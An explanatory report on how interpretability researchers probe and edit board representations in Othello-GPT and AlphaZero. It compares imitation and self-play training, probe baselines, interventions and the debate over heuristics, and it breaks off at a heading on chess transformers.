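# Board representations in transformers trained to predict moves and in self-play agents such as AlphaZero

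## Two ways to train a game-playing network, and how a probe reads one

A neural network that plays a board game turns a position, or the moves that led to it, into long lists of numbers called activations, which it then uses to choose a move. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to establish which facts about the game the activations encode. The game-playing networks they study have been trained in two different ways. An *imitation-trained model* learns to predict the moves in a fixed set of recorded games, which may come from experts, amateurs or a random move generator. A *self-play agent* learns from games against itself, and its training targets are the outcomes of those games and the results of a search over future moves.

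The best-known imitation-trained model in this literature is Othello-GPT, a small transformer, the architecture also used in language models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on transcripts of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. The best-known self-play agent is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, starting from random play and the rules.

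Does a network trained to predict moves represent a game in the same way as one trained through self-play, and can one method test this in both? Researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier they train to predict some property of the position from the network's activations. A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the network received as input and what it was trained to do, so this section describes the training procedures first.

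### Predicting the next move

Othello is played on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters mark rows and numbers mark columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

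In one short Othello opening, Black plays C5, directly above D5, and traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, turning it black. White replies with C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. Black then plays D6, which traps D5 between D6 and D4 and turns it black for the second time. Black now holds C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, and White holds C6 and E4. White moves next and has only two legal moves, C4 and E6.

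Othello-GPT receives very little of this information. Its vocabulary has 60 words, or tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, numbered along the rows. The opening above enters the network as the sequence 21, 22, 28. The sequence doesn't include the colour of any disc, which squares are adjacent, or which discs flipped. The disc on D5 changed colour three times, but D5 has no token because the four centre squares are occupied from the start.

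The network gives each token a vector, at first random and then adjusted in training. Eight layers read from that vector and add to it; this running vector at each token is the *residual stream*. A mask prevents any token's vector from drawing on later moves. From the last vector a linear classifier computes a probability for each of the 60 squares. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the move that the transcript actually contains:

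$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next move}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the move at turn $t$ and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. If the network gives C4 a probability of 1/2 and C4 is the next move, the penalty is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If it had given C4 a probability of 1/100, the penalty would be about 4.6.

The best possible prediction depends on how the games were produced. Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games between people and another on 20 million synthetic games, which were legal but had no strategy. When a generator picks evenly among the legal moves, the network minimises the loss by giving every legal move equal probability and all other moves zero (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026, *MetaOthello*). After C5, C6, D6, for example, C4 and E6 each get a probability of one half. For championship games, the best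 distribution gives more probability to the moves strong players prefer. The loss has no term for winning in either case.

The *board state* determines which moves are legal. It consists of what stands on every square, plus any other facts the rules need, such as whose turn it is. A network could therefore lower its loss by working out the board on the way to its prediction. In principle, it could also learn many correlations between earlier and later moves without ever computing a board. Because the loss does not distinguish between these possibilities, researchers looked inside the network, and Li and colleagues found a board state that could be recovered.

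### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and computes two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The *policy head* gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every move. The *value head* gives $v$, an estimate of the result for the side to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before training, the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

To choose a move in a training game, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree from the root. At every position it favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position there, and that value enters the averages for the moves along the path. Anthony, Tian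 and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a closely related system for the game of Hex, and their selection rule shows how such ingredients combine. A simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$\bar{r}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}} + w\,\frac{p_a}{N_a + 1}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average result of the simulations that took the move, $N_a$ is their number, $N$ counts all visits to the position, $p_a$ is the probability that the network's policy gives the move, and the constants $c$ and $w$ set the weight of the last two terms. The second term grows for neglected moves. The last lets the network steer the search early on, and fades as simulations accumulate.

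AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move during training. Suppose that 600 of them begin with one move, 150 with another and 50 with a third. The search then returns the distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.75, 0.1875, 0.0625)$, with zero for every other move, and AlphaZero picks its move from that distribution. It plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, and the rules fix the outcome $z$: −1, 0 or +1. Each position from the game, paired with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and with $z$, becomes a training example. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

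$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and the adjusted network plays the next games. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the policy towards the search's visit counts, and the last one keeps the weights small. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 steps and 44 million games.

The middle term of AlphaZero's loss, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, is the cross-entropy between the search's move distribution $\pi$ and the network's prediction $p$. If the search put all its weight on a single move $a^*$, the term would reduce to $-\log p_{a^*}$, which is Othello-GPT's loss on one move of a transcript. AlphaZero's policy head therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that the network itself guides.

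Anthony and colleagues based their training scheme, Expert Iteration, on this fact. A slow "expert" (the tree search) produces targets, a fast "apprentice" (the network) learns to predict them, and the improved apprentice makes the next search stronger. To measure how much the form of the target matters, they trained two networks on 100,000 search results in Hex. The network trained to predict only the chosen move mispredicted the search's choice 47.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the one trained to predict the full set of visit counts. Yet the second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Visit counts record which moves were nearly as good as the best, so the network is penalized much less for confusing two close alternatives than for a blunder. A game transcript doesn't grade moves this way, although a network can recover some of that information from move frequencies in a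 large collection.

The two routes share a loss for moves but differ in where the targets come from. Othello-GPT's targets come from a fixed archive, while AlphaZero's come from a search that changes as the network changes, over positions reached in its own play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained its chess networks on a moving window of the latest million self-play positions, and every thousand steps it replaced the network that generated the games. AlphaZero's loss also includes the value term $(z-v)^2$. A fact about a position that helps predict the winner can reduce this term even if it has little bearing on the next move. In next-move prediction, such a fact is useful only so far as the recorded players acted on it.

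### What each network receives

Silver and colleagues encode a chess position for AlphaZero as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes, rather than a list of tokens. Six planes mark the pieces of the side to move, one for each type, and six mark the opponent's. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack includes these 14 planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, plus seven planes for colour, move count, castling rights and moves without progress, for a total of 119. The encoding always orients the board to the side to move, so when Black is to play, it turns the board around and puts Black's pieces in the planes that hold White's when White is to play.

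AlphaZero's input includes a single number for whether the side to move has a knight on a given square. Recovering the board from a later layer therefore shows only that the network kept this information. Recovering the board from Othello-GPT is more informative, because its input is a list of move indices and the colours on the board depend on the whole history of flips.

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, so a transcript contains as much information about the position as a picture of the board would. McGrath and colleagues point out that, by the data processing inequality, no layer of a network can contain more information about the position than its input did. A layer can only put that information into a form that a limited model, such as a probe, can use. The question about Othello-GPT is therefore whether its layers put the board into such a form. AlphaZero's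 input encoding already does this, so research has turned to *concepts*, which are functions of the position that a person has defined. McGrath and colleagues' simplest example has the value 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others, such as a score for how freely each side's pieces can move, take more calculation to derive from the input planes.

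Othello-GPT and AlphaZero differ in the source of their targets, the value term, the input, the game and the architecture, since AlphaZero's network is a convolutional network that works on grids. Comparing the two therefore can't by itself show that a difference in their representations comes from the training method.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Much of the literature on Othello-GPT states its conclusion as a claim about a *world model*, a phrase that two research communities use differently. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a world model predicts what will happen next. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) splits an agent into a large network that learns how its environment behaves and a small controller that learns to act using that network. This report uses the term *forward model* for a network that predicts the next state from a state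 and a move.

In interpretability research on sequence models, a world model is an internal representation from which one can recover the current state. The term has only this meaning below. Chawla and colleagues define an Othello-like game by a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that takes a board and a move and gives the next board. In these terms, a world model represents the board, while a forward model computes the update rule.

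Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the representational sense into testable conditions. They split a network into an early part $f_1$, which maps the input $X$ to activations $Z$, and a late part $f_2$, which maps $Z$ to the output $Y$. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$, such as a linear one, recovers from $Z$ a simplified description of the world that a person could also specify. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers the same description from the raw input, and *emergent* only if none recovers it from the output. It is *causal* if the network's output, or some aspect of it, depends on the description in the way one would predict. In practice these conditions hold only approximately, and a network may combine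 a world model with cruder rules of thumb.

AlphaZero's board fails the "learned" condition because a linear function of the input planes already yields it. AlphaZero's designers also supplied its forward model: the search generates positions using the exact rules of the game, without the network. A concept that no simple function of the planes can reproduce could meet the condition.

### The linear probe and its checks

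A *linear probe* is the usual choice for $g$. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations $x$ at one layer, and labels each position with the property in question. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns to predict the labels; its accuracy on positions held out from training is the result. For a square of the Othello board, Li and colleagues' probe computes

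$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each of the labels black, white and empty, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. McGrath and colleagues use $w^{\top}x + b$ for concepts that vary by degree, such as mobility, and pass the same sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, for yes-or-no concepts. A probe on one Othello-GPT vector has 512 inputs. On one AlphaZero layer it has 16,384, and McGrath and colleagues penalise large weights so that the probe relies on few of them.

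After C5, C6, D6, the probes should output black for C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, white for C6 and E4, and empty for the other 57 squares. Empty squares are easy to identify, even with a linear function of the move list alone, because a square outside the centre is occupied once its token has appeared. Identifying a disc's colour is harder. Discs can be labelled either by colour or by whether they belong to the side to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The central squares D4 and D5 behave in opposite ways under the two schemes.

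| Moves so far | To move | D4, by colour | D4, by owner | D5, by colour | D5, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| C5, C6 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| C5, C6, D6 | White | black | yours | black | yours |

Owner labels depend on whose turn it is, so the label on D4 alternates each turn although its disc doesn't change, while the label on D5 stays the same because its disc flips on every move. The choice of labels mattered a great deal for Othello-GPT. Chawla and colleagues recount that linear probes suffice once the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". AlphaZero's input already uses this scheme.

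A probe can score well even if training has taught the network nothing about the board. In the position above, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right on 57 of the 64 squares. Even random weights preserve much of the input, so linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT err on fewer than 29% of squares, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". The *untrained-network baseline* is the accuracy of the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, and only accuracy above this baseline can reflect training.

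The *input baseline* is the accuracy of the same probe on the raw input, and it corresponds to the "learned" condition. McGrath and colleagues fit each concept from AlphaZero's input planes and from its layers, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to the network. The comparison is a little uneven, as they point out, because a layer has more numbers for the probe to use than the input does, even in an untrained network.

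A *control task* measures how much a probe can achieve through its own capacity by training it on meaningless labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea for language. It assigned each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so accuracy on the real task alone would not have distinguished the two. McGrath and colleagues' version for chess replaces the concept with random numbers. Most chess positions do not recur as words do, so it is doubtful that this kind of control measures the same thing in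 both settings. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the original design, on the ground that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table.

None of these checks shows that the network uses the information a probe decodes. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. An *intervention* tests use by changing the activations and observing the output. Li and colleagues shift the activations at the latest move, in small steps along the probe's gradient, until the probe's output matches a different board. They repeat this at each later layer to keep the original board from being restored. In the opening above, one could edit D5 from black to white, which would increase White's legal moves from two (C4 and E6) to six by adding B5, D3, D7 and F5. If Othello-GPT computes its predictions from the representation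 the probe located, probability should spread to those four added squares, even though the transcript is still C5, C6, D6. *Activation patching* is an intervention that needs no probe. It replaces activations from one input with those the network produced on another and measures the change in output.

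## Othello-GPT, trained to predict legal moves

Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers has eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Li and colleagues trained both versions of the network from random weights. For the championship version, they gathered 140,526 human games from two online archives and trained on 80% of them (about 112,000). For the synthetic version, they drew 20 million training games at random from the tree of legal games and set aside 3.8 million more for validation.

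They then checked, at each move in the validation games, whether the square with the highest predicted probability was legal. The model trained on synthetic games picked an illegal square 0.01% of the time, the model trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained copy 93.29%.

Othello has far too many possible games for the network to store them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. The researchers trained the network on 20 million new games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its rate of illegal predictions in games it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Recall of whole games can't explain this result, but local shortcuts could, because a line of discs that makes a move legal after C5 also appears in games with other openings.

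### Reading the board

Li and colleagues next trained a probe for each square at each layer, with the labels black, white and empty. They used the linear probe described above and a nonlinear one with a hidden layer,

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_1 \operatorname{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong on held-out positions.

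| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
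| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. They seem to recover which squares are occupied but very little about colour. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the discs' colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of the board. The linear probes on the championship network have almost exactly that error rate, and those on the synthetic network do only slightly better.

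With a hidden layer, the probe's error on the network trained on synthetic games fell to 1.7% at layer 7. Its error on the untrained network stayed above 25%, so the probe's extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. Random variation doesn't explain it either, since no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.10 percentage points over 100 repetitions with different seeds. Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced a representation of the board and that this representation was fundamentally nonlinear.

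### Mine and yours

Later work overturned the second part of that conclusion. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda examined individual neurons, the units in each layer that each compute one number from the residual stream. On Black's turns, one neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along a diagonal. On White's turns, it responded to the same two squares with the colours exchanged. In the notation used here, where columns start at 1, the neuron's full pattern is an empty C1, an opponent's disc on D2 and the mover's own disc on E3. This is one of the arrangements that make C1 a legal move, whichever colour is playing.

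Nanda inferred that the network stores the owner of each disc relative to the side to move, and this explains why linear probes for colour failed. Let $o = +1$ if a disc belongs to the side to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = +1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. A disc is black when $o \cdot t = +1$ and white when $o \cdot t = -1$:

| $o$ (owner) | $t$ (turn) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
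| +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | white |

If the activations hold $o$ and $t$ in separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum $ao + bt + c$. No choice of weights makes that sum positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two, because the two sums in each pair add up to $2c$, which can't be both positive and negative. A hidden layer can compute the product of $o$ and $t$, and Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probe did this. To check, he trained linear probes only on positions with Black to move, where colour and owner coincide. They were nearly perfect, and when he swapped their black and white answers, they also worked fairly well on White's turns, though less well in the corners. His task was somewhat easier than the original because he left out the first and last five moves of each game.

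Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the weights of the network trained on synthetic games and labelled each square as mine, yours or empty instead of by colour. Linear probes with these labels classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest layer reported and 99.6% at the best one. Linear probes for colour stayed at about 75%. Nonlinear probes for colour reached 98.7%, still below the best linear probe with the new labels.

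Their baseline for an untrained network is harder to accept. They report 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on random weights, whereas Li and colleagues had found more than 71%. Always answering "empty" would score about 53%, so their probe was probably not fitted as well as it could have been. The 71% figure comes from colour labels, so it isn't an exact baseline for the relabelled probe either. Still, a probe that perfectly detected which squares are occupied, but not whose pieces are on them, would reach only about 76%, far below 99.6%.

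### Editing the board

The probes establish that the board can be recovered. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues applied the gradient intervention described above, with target boards $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square. Each step changes the activation vector $x$ at the latest move:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

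Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the target board, and $\alpha$ scales each step. The edit was made at every layer from a chosen one to the last, because each layer also draws on the unedited vectors of earlier moves.

They compared the $N$ legal moves in $B'$ with the network's $N$ most probable squares and counted the squares wrongly included or left out. On 1,000 test cases whose boards could arise in legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 whose boards could never arise, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more telling because no training game contained those boards, so the network can't have learned their legal moves as continuations of a familiar game.

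The edit worked best when it began at layer 4. Starting earlier disturbed vectors that did not yet reliably encode the board. When it began only in the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but too few layers remained to compute new predictions from it.

Gradient descent is a powerful tool, and Nanda worried that it might push the activations into states unlike any the network normally produces. The relabelled probe allows a plainer edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

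$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. This left 0.10 errors per case when they changed a disc's owner, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit. When they erased a disc, it left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Nothing in this procedure searches for activations that produce a desired answer, so its success is stronger evidence that the network reads the board from these directions.

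### How much of the network the board takes

A transformer with eight layers has to compute in parallel what the board looks like after each move. It can't update the board one move at a time, as an ordinary Othello program would, because a game can have up to 60 moves and a token passes through each layer only once.

Nanda and colleagues traced how the network identifies occupied squares, the easiest part of this computation. Once a square has been played it stays occupied, so attention heads in the first layer only need to copy the list of past moves to the current token. A probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads act and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads attend only to the moves of the side to play and others only to the opponent's, which is consistent with a board stored as mine and yours. The activations also contain a linear signal for the discs that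 the latest move flipped. Subtracting this signal for one flipped disc makes the network predict as if that disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors per case compared with 1.69 without the edit. These findings do not show how the network combines a long history of flips to determine the final owner of every disc.

To find out how small the network could be, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads on random games. Even a network with one layer and one head predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and most of the larger ones exceeded 99%. In their eight-layer network, changing the labels from colour to owner raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.5% in the last three layers. Linear probe accuracy in the first layer was around 91% whether the network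 had one, four or eight layers.

Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the networks use the board they encode. They took two possible continuations of the same game, edited the activations of one at a single layer so that they encoded the board of the other, and compared the resulting predictions. In the eight-layer network, the edit worked in the middle layers, and it worked better early in the game than late. It had no effect at the last two layers, even though a probe recovers the board there almost perfectly. A network with four layers and one head showed similar results. The edit failed in a one-layer network, and they concluded that shallow networks encode the board linearly without using it.

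That conclusion may be too strong for the one-layer case. After an edit to the only layer's output, just the final classifier remains, so the network has no further step to turn a changed board into changed legal moves. Edits at the last layers of the deep network fail in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that a board probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether later computation depends on the board at that layer.

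### Random games and championship games

The two versions of Othello-GPT have the same design and loss, so differences in their board representations may reflect their training data. With nonlinear probes, the lowest error was 9.4% for the championship network and 1.7% for the synthetic one. Both are well below the untrained network's 25.4%, but the championship network's board representation is much less complete. Its probe error is lowest at layer 4 and rises steadily afterwards, while the synthetic network's error keeps falling until layer 7.

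Li and colleagues also edited each square of the encoded board in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves good players choose.

The network trained on synthetic games represents the board better, but it also saw nearly 180 times as many games, which alone could explain the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that learning strategy weakens a network's board representation, though Nanda suggests a reason it might. Two directions per square take up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, a large share, and a set of shortcuts that use fewer dimensions could give acceptable but worse predictions. By a related argument,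 an agent trained on reward would drop any board facts it doesn't need for winning.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives some evidence on the effect of size. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language-model designs (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on subsets of both collections. The percentages below show how often the top prediction was illegal for GPT-2 without earlier training on language.

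| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6 |
| 2 million | – | 10.4 |
| Full collection | 5.6 | below 0.1 |

With 20,000 training games, the network trained on championship games made fewer illegal predictions than the one trained on random games. The same was true of the other six designs, whose error rates ranged from 4.8% to 17.3% with championship games and from 23.7% to 37.8% with random games. The full championship collection, with well under 200,000 games, also gave a lower error rate than 200,000 random games. The network trained on random games therefore makes far fewer illegal predictions only when it has far more data.

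This comparison has two limits. Each network seems to have been tested on the same kind of games it was trained on, and human games are more predictable, so a network can often predict a legal move by predicting a popular one. Legal-move accuracy is also a different measure from board-probe accuracy. Training a network on about 112,000 random games and then probing it for the board would separate the effect of strategic play from that of the number of training games, but neither study reports this experiment. Nanda and colleagues also did not apply the mine-and-yours labels to the championship network, so it is unknown how much of its 9.4% probe error comes from the network and how much from the choice of colour labels.

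### One rule or many

Researchers broadly agree that the network trained on synthetic games represents the board and uses that representation, but they disagree about whether it has learned a coherent model of Othello or a large collection of special cases.

A legal move must trap discs in at least one of eight directions. Lin and colleagues argued in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that the network handles this piecemeal instead of applying one general rule to every square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises an example from that post, in which a neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but D4 could belong to either player, so other neurons would have to correct the errors.

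Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activity from the owner of each square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. They fitted the trees on 6,000 games and limited them to four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the activity of such neurons with their trees' output, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

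The researchers also ran a finer test of whether particular neurons handle particular patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that each make the square a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern and measured the probability of the move in positions where only one of the two patterns was present. If the neurons do what their trees describe, this probability should fall more when the move's legality depends on the first pattern.

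| Share of cases in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10%, all 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Below 1%, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Below 10%, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 1%, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The effect is specific, at roughly three to four times that of the control across all squares. The five- to tenfold effect in Singh and colleagues' abstract holds only for the outer squares, under the stricter criteria. The effect is also incomplete, since in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the neurons were removed. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting that the move was legal.

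The rule-based neurons do not count against a world model if the term means, as it does here, a representation from which the board can be recovered. Most of their rules refer to which squares are mine, yours or empty, and so presuppose a board. In the terms that Chawla and colleagues use for Othello-like games, layers 5 and 6 implement the rule for legal moves, while earlier layers produce the board that the update rule would give. Singh and colleagues themselves describe rule-like computation that rests on a linear world model. They also report that the model appears to have no backup copy of the board. A probe on layer 5 read the squares with 99.4% accuracy, but after they deleted the probe's directions and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, which they treat as chance.

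Counting every playable square, direction and length of run that fits on the board, there are 960 ways for a single line to make a move legal. A layer with 2,048 neurons could give each pattern its own neuron, and together those neurons would compute the legality rule exactly. A transformer that receives squares as unrelated tokens has no built-in way to apply one rule everywhere, so a large "bag" of separate cases is a natural form for even a perfect solution. The stronger objection from heuristics is that the early layers compute the board using rules, like the one about A4, that are only approximately right.

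### Boards that share their legal moves

Another challenge is that Othello-GPT's loss function requires the board only for finding legal moves, and many different boards have the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello transcripts treat such boards as equivalent. They gave a trained network a small new task and looked at how it generalised, rather than probing its activations.

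They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two transcripts that lead to the same board share a label. They then trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions on other transcripts. After 100 repetitions with new random labels, they computed two scores. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the board that a transcript $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D$ for the network after training on dataset $D$, the scores are

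$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

both rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. The first is high if the network gives the same answer for two routes to the same board. The second is high if it gives unrelated answers for different boards.

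The 12-layer transformer predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB, while a transformer that had not been trained on Othello games before the new task scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore left R-IB almost unchanged but lowered D-IB, which means it made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

Vafa and colleagues split the second score to see which boards the transformer confused. It scored 0.625 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. They found a gap in the same direction for all five architectures they tried, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Networks trained on next moves tend to merge boards that have the same legal moves, but only partially, since 0.458 is well above zero.

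This result is limited to a narrow range of early positions, because all the transcripts come from 210 reorderings of one ten-move opening, cut off at each length. It is also unclear why the untrained transformer scored so high. One possible explanation is that two shortened transcripts with the same set of moves often lead to the same board, so a network could score well by comparing sets of moves, without encoding any rules.

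A second experiment in the same work suggests the opposite. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three new tasks that depend on the whole board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. The transformer already trained on Othello scored 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6%, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for the one without that training. Legal moves alone do not determine these answers, so move prediction must have taught the transformer more about the board than which moves are legal.

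Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the first experiment also do better on the second, but they give the correlations without a sign. For accuracy on the edge task, recomputing the correlation from their published scores for all ten networks gives the same size, 0.96, but a negative sign, so higher scores went with worse transfer. Most of this correlation comes from one network, an untrained recurrent network with the best combined score and the worst accuracy. The transfer results therefore give no reason to treat a low score on the first experiment as evidence that a network lacks a representation of the board.

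The work also reports that when networks learned to output the full board, the boards they produced often contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves. This can be reconciled with the probe results, since a probe that is right on 99.6% of squares would still get at least one of 64 squares wrong on about 23% of boards if its errors were independent. A loss that rewards only legal predictions favors accuracy on the squares that affect legality, so the errors may fall mostly on other squares.

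The distinction between a board and its legal moves also matters for Yuan and Søgaard's main claim. They looked for a linear map from one trained model's final-layer activations to another's. One version fitted the map using matching positions from 1,000 games, and another used no matched examples. They report up to 99% accuracy without matched examples, along with highly similar features across models, and regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. But the final layer feeds directly into the move prediction, so two networks that spread probability evenly over the legal moves must share that information in their last layer, however they handle the rest of the board. The similarity could therefore reflect a shared list of legal moves rather than a shared board. Editing a single disc in a model's representation can distinguish between these explanations.

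Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the board correctly in the original network with the earliest layer at which the network's own output classifier would give the right legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were sometimes available at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same was true when the probes had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. But editing the encoded board after move 30 still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors per case against 1.99 with no edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network computes legal moves from the board and also, in parallel, by simpler methods.

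The rules of Othello may partly explain the falling accuracy. Once every row, column and diagonal through a disc is full, no later move can flip that disc or use it to trap another. Its colour no longer affects which moves are legal, so training to predict random legal moves doesn't reward the network for tracking it. The colour still affects the final score, so tracking it would help a value head trained to predict the winner.

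## Transformers trained on chess transcripts

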